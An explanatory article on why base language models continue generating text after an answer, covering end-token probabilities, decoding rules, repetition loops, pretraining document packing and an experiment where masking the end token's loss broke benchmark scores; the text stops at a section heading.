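# Why base language models keep generating text after an answer, and how instruction tuning corrects it

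## What a base model does with a question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, largely from the web. This stage takes most of the computing. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. The assistants that most people have used went through further stages, usually starting with instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses.

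When given a question, a base model may answer correctly and then continue with a second question, an exercise, a line from another speaker or a paragraph about something else. Sometimes it doesn't answer at all. Instruction-tuned models mostly answer once and stop. The difference comes from how language models produce text.

### Tokens and the generation loop

Language models read and write in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to the network receiving the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. A vocabulary also includes special tokens that stand for no visible text. The important one here is the end token, which marks the end of a text.

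Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During pretraining, the right answer is whichever token comes next in the document, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the document continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all the training text.

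That penalty doesn't depend on whether a question got a good answer. If a document in the collection follows one question with another, then another question is the right prediction at that point.

To generate text, the software runs the predictor in a loop, picking a token, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:" to suggest that an answer should follow. The most probable next token might be "Charles", and once that is added, the next might be "Darwin". At each step, the software can either take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or sample one at random according to the probabilities.

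The text now ends in "Darwin", and a person would consider the question answered. The loop has no built-in test for that. It runs the model again, gets another set of probabilities, picks another token, and repeats this until something stops it.

### How the loop ends

The software stops generating text when the loop picks the end token, which is part of the model's vocabulary and has some probability of coming next at every step. This is the only way of stopping that depends on the model's own prediction, so the model must have learned when to expect the end token. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020) describes a Chinese version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose pretraining included no end token. Without further training, it always generated text until it hit the maximum length.

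Another way to end the output is a stop string, a piece of text such as "Question:" that the person running the model chooses in advance. The software cuts off the output when the string appears, so this works only if the model produces the string. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) ran GPT-2 until it produced a full stop or reached 40 tokens. In 79 of 500 runs, the unmodified model reached the limit without producing a full stop.

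The last is a length limit, which ends the loop after a set number of tokens even if the text is unfinished. *Text generation*, a guide to the AI company Hugging Face's software library, demonstrates this with Mistral 7B, a base model, and the prompt "1, 2", the start of a number sequence with no natural end. Under the library's default limit of 20 tokens, the model counts up to 5 before the limit stops it. With a limit of 50 new tokens, it counts up to 16 and is cut off after a comma.

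Commercial services tell their customers which of these events occurred. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for responses that finished naturally, hit a stop string or reached the length limit, and for other cases such as refusals and calls to outside tools. A program that ignores the code can easily treat a truncated response as complete.

### The moon-landing example

The best-known example of a base model failing to answer comes from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's 27 January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. The announcement compared the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

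OpenAI asked both GPT-3 and InstructGPT to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The others asked for the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT replied in a single sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained the result in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as though the prompt were "text on a random webpage". GPT-3's output did not explain gravity, relativity or the Big Bang, though the article says it did. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, suggests more specifically that the training data may contain lists of questions. A web page that opens with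 a request to explain something to a six-year-old could well be a list of essay topics or writing exercises. The next line on such a page is another request, so GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction.

In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin pair the moon landing example with one from early work on GPT models. The prompt is a request to translate "The small dog" into French, and the output is "The small dog crossed the road." The model continued the last few words, and the instruction had no visible effect.

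People picked these samples to make a point, and OpenAI was presenting a new product, so the samples show that the behaviour happens but not how often. OpenAI also had broader evidence that GPT-3 served its users poorly. The people it hired to compare outputs preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But that comparison covered the quality of responses in general and did not single out failures to answer or to stop.

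The behaviour persisted after GPT-3. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a much newer model, Ministral 3 8B, on one prompt, in which someone overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The page notes that the base version "isn't broken"; it continues a piece of text, as it was trained to do.

### Kinds of failure

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The outputs below are invented, but each stands for a common kind.

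| Kind of failure | Invented output |
|---|---|
| No answer, only a continuation of the prompt | "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?" |
| An answer, then a new question | "Canberra. What is the longest river in Australia?" |
| An answer, then another speaker's line | "Canberra. Student: And when did it become the capital?" |
| An answer, then unrelated document text | "Canberra. Filed under Travel. Sign up for our newsletter." |
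| An answer that falls into repetition | "Canberra is the capital. Canberra is the capital. Canberra is" |

The first four could come from a quiz sheet, a workbook, a classroom transcript and a travel blog, respectively. The moon-landing output and the one with the untranslated word "dog" both belong in the first row.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar' (2025)*, a study of models taking the American bar exam, documents a clear case of the second row. Before the study's own fine-tuning, Llama 2 responded to an exam question, then made up another with answer options, chose one, and kept going until it reached the token limit. The prompt in that instance was few-shot, meaning that it showed worked examples before the real question, but the researchers saw the same behaviour with every type of prompt they tried. Llama 2 was the only model in the study that did this.

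Repetition differs from the other behaviors because few real documents say the same thing hundreds of times. It comes partly from how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that the resulting text is generic and often quite repetitive. Tuned models can also repeat themselves. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of text formatting, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tuned Google model, occasionally repeated a single character until it ran out of tokens.

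### Extra text and verbosity

An output can be too long because it contains extra text or because the answer is verbose. Extra text is whatever a model generates after its first complete answer. An answer is verbose if it is longer than it needs to be. If a model answers the question about Australia with a paragraph on how Canberra came to be chosen over Sydney and Melbourne, and then stops, the answer is verbose but there is no extra text. In the output "Canberra. What is the capital of Fiji?", the answer is as short as it could be, and everything after it is extra text.

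By this definition, the first row of the table contains no extra text, because there is no answer for it to follow. Repetition counts as extra text if it follows a complete answer, but not if the model starts looping halfway through the answer and never completes it.

Others in the field use these terms more loosely. Microsoft's notes on its small base model Phi-2, for instance, list extra text after the first answer under "verbosity". This merges two problems associated with different models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models tend to write longer, more structured responses than base models. Someone who only counted tokens might therefore conclude that instruction tuning had made the stopping problem worse.

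A length limit blurs the distinction further, because it cuts off both kinds of output in the same way. *LatentMD* limited each model to 7,168 tokens per response. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached that limit on 12 to 13% of prompts, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. *LatentMD* attributes this to the repetition loops already mentioned and to Gemini's tendency to write two to three times as much as the other models on the same prompts. The stop code would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the text.

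### What it costs in use

The most obvious problem with generating text after the answer is wasted computation, because every token requires another run of the network. If an answer takes two tokens and generation continues to a limit of 500, 498 of the 500 runs produce text nobody asked for, and the user has to wait for all of them.

Extra text also breaks software that expects only an answer. In the bar-exam case, the prompt asked for JSON, a format that programs can read directly, and an invented exam question after a JSON record makes the whole output invalid. The invented material generally began with a "Question:" label, so the researchers wrote their parsing script to remove it. This works when the extra text follows a pattern, but unrelated document text is much harder for a script to identify.

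Unfinished outputs can also spoil measurements. *LatentMD* leaves truncated responses out of its scores, which shrinks the sample for any model that often runs long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of Flash, lost 803 of its 4,179 responses this way, and the researchers dropped it from the main analysis because its results could no longer be compared well with those of the other models.

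An automatic grader can also mark a correct answer wrong because of the text after it. A grader that compares the whole output with "Canberra" will reject "Canberra. What is the longest river in Australia?" A grader that takes the last number in the output as the solution to a sum will pick up a number from the invented exercise that follows it. The score appears to measure knowledge or reasoning, but it partly measures whether the model stops after answering, and someone has to read the outputs to find this out. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports an apparent decline in a model's reasoning that turned out to be long, irrelevant continuations after its answers.

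## How the chance of stopping is set at each token

Whether an output ends at a given step depends on the probability the model gives the end token and on the rule the software uses to pick a token. Either one can cause a base model to continue past its answer.

### The stopping formula

Let hₜ be the probability of the end token at step t, assuming the output has got that far. The output passes step t with probability 1 − hₜ. If the software samples from the model's probabilities as they stand, the chance that the output is still running after n steps is

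S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The probability of the end token depends on the text so far. So when the formula covers all the outputs a prompt could lead to, hₜ is the average of this probability over the outputs that have not ended before step t.

When h, the chance of stopping at each token, is small, outputs can run very long. With h fixed at 0.01, 37% of outputs are still running after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. With h fixed at 0.001, the figures are 90% and 61%. A fixed h ends the same proportion of the remaining outputs at each token, so the number still running decays exponentially. Real values of h vary widely from token to token, but Cheng and colleagues found that output lengths in three model families typically fell off exponentially too.

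Cheng and colleagues also prove that sampling the next token is equivalent to making two draws. In the first, the output stops with probability h. If it continues, the second draw picks an ordinary token, with each token's probability divided by 1 − h so that they sum to 1. An ordinary token with original probability p is therefore still picked with probability (1 − h) × p/(1 − h) = p. This holds even if the network itself doesn't have two stages.

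The two-draw view separates what to write from when to stop. A model can choose tokens well enough to produce the right answer while its h, the chance of stopping at each token, is badly suited to what the user wants. In a base model h is low almost everywhere, because most positions in a training document come before its end.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model has answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It now assigns these invented probabilities to the next token: 0.55 to a new line, 0.30 to the end token, and 0.15 to all other tokens combined.

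Greedy decoding always picks the new line, so the output continues and the 30% chance of stopping has no effect. With sampling, the model stops here 30% of the time.

Suppose h is 0.001 at every later step. An output that continues past "Paris." contains 1,000 tokens of extra text on average. Since 70% of outputs continue past it, the average over all outputs is 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 tokens. A cap of 500 extra tokens lowers this average to about 276, and about 42% of all outputs reach the cap.

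The table varies the two probabilities.

| h right after "Paris." | h at every later step | Average extra tokens, no cap | Average extra tokens, cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 700 | 276 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 100 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 10 | 4 |

Instruction tuning raises h, the chance of stopping, at the step right after the answer. Raising h at that step from 0.30 to 0.99 cuts the average number of tokens generated after the answer from 700 to 10, even if h stays the same at all later steps.

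Greedy decoding compares the end token's probability with that of the most likely other token, not with the total probability of continuing. If the end token had a probability of 0.40 and ten other tokens had 0.06 each, greedy decoding would stop, even though the total probability of continuing is 0.60. In the "Paris." example, the new line has most of the probability of continuing, so greedy decoding picks it over the end token.

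### Decoding rules that remove the end token

Software often narrows the choice of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1.

After "Paris.", nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the new line, so the output can't stop there. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps both the new line and the end token, which raises the end token's chance from 0.30 to 0.35. At later steps, the end token's probability is only 0.001, so it will rarely be among the top two and the output will rarely be able to stop.

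In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that such rules can keep an output from ever ending. They built a network that always gives the end token some probability but ranks it last. Plain sampling from this network is certain to stop eventually, but any rule that discards at least the lowest-ranked token removes the end token at every step, so the output never ends.

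The proof shows only that such a network can exist, so the researchers also tested small trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time. The networks had to complete Wikipedia sentences from the first ten tokens, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, the simpler of two designs failed to finish about 12% of the time and the other about 1.5%. Nucleus sampling with a very low threshold of 0.2 failed in roughly one case in a thousand, and plain sampling always finished.

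GPT-2 is closer to present models. Welleck and colleagues further trained its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia passages that each finished with an end token. Even after this training, 37.91% of its continuations under greedy decoding reached the limit of 500 tokens. The model was continuing encyclopedia text, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a model runs on after answering a question.

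One remedy they proposed is to keep the end token among the candidates whatever its rank. This restores the guarantee that the text will end, but it may still repeat itself for a long time first. They also built a version of GPT-2 whose end-token probability can only rise as the text gets longer. All its continuations finished within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

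### When a model is certain to end

Even when the choice of tokens isn't narrowed, an output can continue forever without h ever reaching zero, because h can shrink too fast. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model "tight" if its outputs end with probability 1. A model is tight if and only if hₜ equals 1 at some step or the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is infinite.

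When h is small, 1 − h is close to e^(−h), so the product S(n) is close to e raised to minus the sum of the h's. The chance that the model is still generating text therefore falls to zero if the sum grows without limit, but stays above zero if the sum levels off.

In two of their examples, the chance of stopping at each step, h, starts at one half. In the first, h goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these values is infinite, and the chance of still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. In the second, h falls roughly exponentially: 0.50, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05. About 30% of this model's outputs would go on forever.

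Du and colleagues also prove that every Transformer of fixed depth is tight. Most current large language models are Transformers. They show that the numbers inside the network stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so h never falls below some fixed positive value.

The guarantee is of little practical use here. If the floor is one in a million, an output might take a million tokens to end. Even when every output ends, the average length can be infinite, as in the example where h goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The theorem also assumes plain sampling, and the guarantee can fail under greedy decoding, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling. When a base model runs to its length limit, the cause is a low h or the decoding rule, not a Transformer's inability to stop.

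### Why repetition feeds itself

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the end token gets little probability when the model predicts another token with high confidence. Repetition produces this kind of confidence. If the next token of a repeated sentence has a probability of 0.999, the end token's probability, h, is at most 0.001.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by repeating a sentence up to 100 times and feeding the result to a Transformer trained on Wikipedia. After one repetition, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probabilities rose with further repetitions, then levelled off. The same happened with sentences of randomly chosen tokens, although the probabilities rose faster and higher for ordinary sentences. The model had seen few such repetitions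 in training, as only about 0.02% of sentences in the training text repeated the one before.

Greedy decoding tends towards repetition because it produces sentences that already have high probability, and repetition reinforces such sentences most strongly. Sampling sometimes picks a less probable token, which can break the pattern before it becomes established.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurement to 200 repetitions and to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 repetitions, the typical token in a loop had a probability of about 0.9975 in the model with the weakest effect, and higher in the others. That leaves at most about 0.0025 for all other tokens combined, including the end token.

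The probability that a loop continues is the same kind of product as the stopping formula, using the probability of each repeated token. For example, if each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.999 (an invented figure), the full sentence repeats with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. On average, it then repeats about 100 more times, which adds roughly 1,000 tokens of extra text if the loop began after the answer.

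Nucleus sampling can remove even the small chance of leaving a repetition loop. With a threshold of 0.9, any token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when every token in it is the only candidate. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of their test passages were locked through the last ten repetitions under nucleus sampling, compared with none under plain sampling.

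Those passages were repeated on purpose, so the percentages don't measure how often loops arise in use. In ordinary generation with the developers' recommended settings, two of the models looped on 0% and 7% of requests for prose, and on 21% and 16% of requests for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON. A loop can also persist without being locked. When the choice of tokens wasn't narrowed but the temperature was 0.6, a setting that favours probable tokens, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they hit the 3,000-token limit.

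#### What causes the loops

Part of the mechanism is attention, which a Transformer uses to weight earlier tokens by how much they should influence the next one. Recent tokens tend to get a lot of weight. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of loops in reasoning models, found that this weight rises abnormally once repeated text fills the recent context. The added weight makes another repeat more probable, which in turn adds more repeated text.

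*Qwen-Scope* (2026) intervened on internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can turn up or down. Amplifying the features associated with endless repetition made normal outputs more repetitive, and suppressing them reduced looping. The same features were also active in useful repetition, so training a model to suppress them could harm its ability to repeat things when it should.

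It is less clear why trained networks have this tendency. Some researchers trace it to repetition in the training text, others to copying mechanisms in the network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared two model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, that were trained on the same documents. The test repeatedly took the most probable next token while showing the model only the last two tokens. In six of the seven models, this most often led to a new line. The Pythia models often then produced new lines indefinitely, while the GPT-Neo models almost always moved on to something else. The training text alone evidently didn't determine the outcome, but a two-token window with no prompt is far from normal use, and adding a nine-token prompt can change the result.

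#### Penalties for repeating

Software can also lower the score of a token that would continue a repetition. One widely used penalty, DRY, grows with the length of the repeated passage, but it restarts its count at new lines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to avoid spoiling formatting. Chen and Wang found that it can therefore miss loops made of very short lines. They added a penalty based on how many times the passage has already occurred, which cut the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to none across 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

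Penalties can reduce accuracy because a lot of repetition is legitimate. DRY on its own lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations reuse the same expressions. A penalty can also break a loop without ending the output. It lowers the probability of the repeated token, and the next token may be either the end token or the start of a new exercise.

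### Does learning to stop have a cost?

If a model predicts the end poorly, should it learn to predict it at all? Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training examples finished with an end token, then tested them on sequences longer than any in training.

To compare only the content, they took the decision about stopping away from both. The software blocked the end token, and the evaluation cut each output at the best place. The networks that had learned to predict the end token mostly did worse:

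| Task | Longest training sequence | Test sequences | With end token | Without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets, recurrent network | 116 tokens | 950–1,050 tokens | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Turning commands into actions, recurrent network | 22 actions | up to 48 actions | 18% | 61% |
| Turning commands into actions, Transformer | 22 actions | up to 48 actions | 53% | 58% |

The bracket score measures how reliably the network favours the correct closing bracket, and the other two rows give the share of sequences that were entirely correct. On the command task, Newman and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven limits on training length. The recurrent network without the end token won every time, while the Transformer without it won nine times, tied once and lost once. In German-to-English translation, neither the networks with the end token nor those without it had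 a consistent advantage.

The researchers' explanation is that predicting the end encourages a network to track its position. In the bracket task, the internal states of networks trained with the end token were spread out by position in the sequence. On sequences longer than any in training, these states fell outside the range the networks had learned from, and the predictions got worse. In the command task, the internal states got stuck once the end token became the most probable choice. If the software then blocked the end token, the network tended to repeat its last action or produce irrelevant ones.

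These results don't show that present models would be better off without an end token. As Newman and colleagues point out, a network without one isn't usable by itself, because something else has to decide where the output ends. Their networks were small, each learned a single task, and the advantage of training without the token was unclear in the one task that used real human language. They also studied networks that stopped too early, whereas a base model runs on. In the command task, the Transformer got 0% of the long sequences right when it could stop by itself, against 53% with the end token blocked.

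Later work supports the narrower point that h can depend on the lengths seen in training. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) found that small Transformers ended too early on inputs longer than their training examples. When the task was to copy the input, the part they produced was correct. Other obstacles also limit longer outputs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) got Transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training by changing the data format and the way the network represents position. Success still varied widely with the network's random starting values and the order of the training data.

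Training can also lower h. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites work by Yue and colleagues on models tuned with long captions. These models often kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture, which the paper attributes partly to a reduced end-token probability.

Training can even give the end token a meaning other than "the text is finished". In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) trained models to write the missing middle of a document, given the text before and after the gap. The end token came where the middle joined the text after the gap, so the models learned to produce it there, even halfway through a sentence. When a model didn't produce it within a reasonable number of tokens, the middle it wrote was often a poor fit.

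## What pretraining teaches a model about where text ends

A base model learns h, the chance of stopping at each token, from the end tokens in its training text. Developers normally insert one after each document when they prepare the text. Ordinary pretraining text has no marker for the end of an answer.

### How developers pack documents into sequences

A network trains on sequences of a fixed length, but documents vary in length. Developers therefore join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, a method called packing. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes a standard version, which converts each document to tokens, adds an end token after it and joins everything into one stream. It then cuts the stream every 1,024 tokens, regardless of where documents begin or end.

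Suppose the first three documents have 700, 500 and 1,100 tokens.

| Sequence | Contents |
|---|---|
| First | All 700 tokens of document 1, an end token, the first 323 tokens of document 2 |
| Second | The last 177 tokens of document 2, an end token, the first 846 tokens of document 3 |
| Third | The last 254 tokens of document 3, an end token, then the next documents |

At every position, the model is trained to predict the next token in the stream. After the last token of a document, the next token is the end token, so the model is trained to predict endings as well as words. A cut between sequences isn't treated as an ending. In *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, the target at the last position of a sequence is the first token of the next sequence.

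The cuts do remove context. In the example, the model has to predict the end of document 2 from only its last 177 tokens. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which sequences of 8,192 tokens split *Moby-Dick* into 35 pieces, and only the last contains the end of the book.

Some packing methods avoid unnecessary cuts. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) splits only documents that are too long for one sequence, then combines the pieces into sequences without cutting them further. Filler tokens, called padding, take up any leftover space. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) takes a similar approach, with end tokens as the filler, because the team's training software would otherwise split documents at random.

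The end token doesn't always mark the real end of a document. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind prepared the text for its model Gopher. The procedure took an extract of up to 30,720 bytes from a document, added a start token and an end token to it, joined ten extracts and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. Short documents always kept their real endings. Under the procedure's formula for choosing extracts, an extract from a novel of 500,000 bytes had less than a 5% chance of reaching the last page. Otherwise, the end token came wherever the extract stopped, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

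Packing also determines what comes after an end token. The simplest packing method in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) picks the next document at random from the whole collection, so a news story may follow a piece of code. The model therefore learns to follow an end token with the start of an unrelated document. This normally has no effect in use, because the software stops generating text when the model picks the end token.

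### Why an answer is rarely an ending

If a web page lists 20 questions, each followed by its answer, and ends after the last answer, then another question follows 19 of the answers and the end token follows one. If the model can't tell which answer is last, its best prediction after each answer is a 5% chance of the end token.

The training penalty leads to the same figure. For the choice between ending and continuing, the total penalty over the page is

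−19 ln(1 − h) − ln h

The average penalty is smallest, at about 0.20 per answer, when h is 0.05. A model that gave the end token a 90% chance after every answer would suit a user with one question, but its average penalty on this page would be about 2.19, eleven times as high.

The network gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the end token's score in proportion to h where the document continues, and raises it in proportion to 1 − h where the document ends. At h = 0.05, the 19 decreases add up to 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, and the single increase is also 0.95, so h stays at 0.05.

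When h is 5%, greedy decoding almost always continues past the first answer, and sampling stops there 5% of the time. If h is 5% after every answer and zero everywhere else, the model writes an average of 19 more question-and-answer pairs, as many as remained on the original page.

The 5% is an average over all the answers on the page, but a user's prompt usually looks like the start of a page. On a page of 20 questions, the chance that the text ends after the first answer is zero. A model that can recognise the first answer, for instance because the questions are numbered, should learn this.

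For a prompt with one question, the most important factor is how often the training text contains documents with just one question and one answer. Suppose the collection has one such document for every 20-question page. Then two of every 21 answers, or 9.5%, come last in their document, but half of all first answers do. A small number of short documents can therefore change h a great deal after a first answer, which is the case that matters to a user, if the model can recognise that it has just given a first answer.

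The figure can be lower on real pages, because comments, links or a copyright notice often follow the last answer. Cleaning can also remove the answers themselves. According to Freeburg, C4, a large collection of web text, kept only lines that ended in sentence punctuation, so the filter would keep a line ending in a question mark but drop a one-word answer without a full stop. Some quiz pages could therefore have reached the model as lists of questions with no answers, much like GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt.

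Freeburg found 141 chapter headings in the Project Gutenberg text of *Moby-Dick*. If each heading opens one section, only the last of the 141 sections ends the book, so the end of a section is the end of the document 0.7% of the time. Even a complete section can therefore be a poor place to predict the end token.

Document length also affects how many endings a model is trained on. Freeburg mentions a web collection whose median document has 244 tokens and a book collection whose median is 77,297. Counting the end token, a web document of median length has one ending in 245 tokens, while a book of median length has one in 77,298. Most of the endings in training therefore probably come from short documents.

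A model that has learned to recognise the end of documents should give the end token a higher probability wherever the text looks finished. For example, if many training documents end with a block of code, the model might stop after a piece of code but continue after a quiz answer.

### An experiment with the end token left out

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, by Zhixuan Li, Jiangan Yuan and Han Xu at Baidu (June 2026), shows what can happen when a model isn't trained to predict the end token. The researchers came across this while trying to explain a bad test result.

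They had continued pretraining a partly trained model on 200 billion tokens, of which 50% were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, with relative gains of 1% to 46%. The exception was BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

The score also halved on questions with a short list of allowed answers, such as multiple-choice questions, while results on mathematics and other reasoning tests were improving. The obvious explanation, that the extra training had damaged the model's reasoning, therefore seemed unlikely. To find the cause, Li and colleagues read the outputs for the 5,545 questions, out of 6,511, that had a short list of allowed answers.

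For each question, the evaluation software extracted an answer from the model's response and compared it with the correct one. After the continued pretraining, the extracted text began with the correct answer in 69.25% of cases, up from 50.39%. However, 62.66% of these correct openings had extra text after them, compared with 0.18% before. The software marked the answers with extra text wrong because they didn't match the correct answer exactly.

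The extra text averaged 394 characters across all responses that began with a correct answer, or about 630 characters across only those that had extra text. In about 60% of the cases with extra text, it began with a special token that opens a web document in Baidu's training data. One response gave the correct answer, "Yes", and immediately continued with the address and title of a page on a finance forum.

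#### The cause

The end tokens were in the right places in the training data and made up 0.1% of all tokens. But the training code masked their loss, so the model was never trained to predict them, even though it received them as input between documents.

Masking the loss at the ends of documents also removes the only updates that raise the end token's score. Training still lowers that score at every position where a document continues. Document ends made up 0.1% of the run's 200 billion tokens, so masking removed about 200 million upward updates and kept all the downward ones. With nothing to balance the downward updates, h would tend to fall throughout the run.

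This may also explain the web addresses. The loss still covered the token after each end token, which was often the marker for a new web document, so the model kept learning what follows an end token while it unlearned the end token itself. When the text seemed complete, the start of a new document was a natural prediction. Li and colleagues don't test this account, but they also connect the marker with how the model learned document boundaries.

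#### The repair

The researchers repeated the run with the end token's loss restored. They kept the data, the network and all other training settings the same.

| Measure | Before the 200 billion tokens | Loss masked | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score, all questions | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extracted text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Correct openings the scorer accepted | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
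| Correct openings with extra text | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |
| Median length of the extracted text | 3 characters | 96 characters | 3 characters |

All rows except the first cover the 5,545 questions with a short list of allowed answers. For these questions, the score is the share of correct openings multiplied by the share of those that the scorer accepted. With the loss masked, the score is 0.6925 × 0.3734, or 25.86%. With the loss restored, it is 0.6931 × 0.9969, or 69.09%. The share of correct openings barely changed between the two runs, so almost all of the difference came from what followed the answer.

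Some of the rejected responses were actually wrong. In one, the correct option was A and the model answered "(A) and (B)", which counts as a correct opening followed by extra text. Such responses can't have been common in the repaired model, since the scorer accepted nearly all of its responses that opened correctly.

#### Why the other benchmarks rose

A benchmark can hide the problem if it doesn't require the model to generate text. The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing tool, lists several ways to score a model, including comparing the probabilities it gives to a set of ready-made answers. The model generates no text under this method, so a failure to stop can't affect its score. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU often work this way. Li and colleagues' MMLU scores differed by less than one point between the masked and repaired runs, although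 they don't state how they scored each test.

Masking the loss may have held down even some of the scores that rose. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the model scored 28.05 before the continued pretraining, 32.32 with the loss masked and 42.07 with it restored. The last increase amounts to 16 more problems solved. Masking may have hidden most of the improvement on this test, but nobody would have noticed, because the score still went up. Restoring the loss made little difference on several other tests, and a few scores fell slightly.

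### Is masking the usual cause?

The experiment is good evidence about this training run. The two versions differed in one setting, and the share of accepted answers on BBH rose from about 37% to nearly 100% over thousands of questions. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that change. The small changes on other benchmarks are hard to interpret because there was only one run of each version and the paper doesn't give the model's size.

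In the standard packing method, the end token is an ordinary target, so masking it can't be the general explanation for why base models run on. The 20-question count shows why a model trained this way would still continue after an answer, since that prediction would be accurate for the documents it was trained on.

There is also direct evidence that training on end tokens isn't enough to make a model stop reliably. Welleck and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia passages that each ended with an end token, yet under greedy decoding it still often generated text up to the length limit.

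Evidence from programming models is broader but less controlled. In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked ten models to write single functions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Correct solutions typically ended between the 100th and 200th token, but many outputs were much longer. The extra text included explanations, tests, alternative solutions and sometimes nonsense that continued to the limit. Across the full study, all ten models produced unnecessary output at least some of the time.

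In Solovyeva and Castor's tests, CodeLlama-7B often ran to about 1,000 tokens in Python but not in Java, while Phi4-4B did the opposite. A model that had never learned to predict the end token would probably run long in both languages, so the difference suggests that h depends on the kind of text the model is writing. But they tested a mixture of base and tuned models and didn't report how any of them had learned to use end tokens, so we can't tell from their results how common masking is.

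The same fault can arise in later training. If developers use the end token as filler and their software leaves filler out of the loss, it also leaves out the real end tokens. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) uses a different filler token for this reason. Li and colleagues don't explain how the mask got into their own code.

### Why did the repaired model stop so well?

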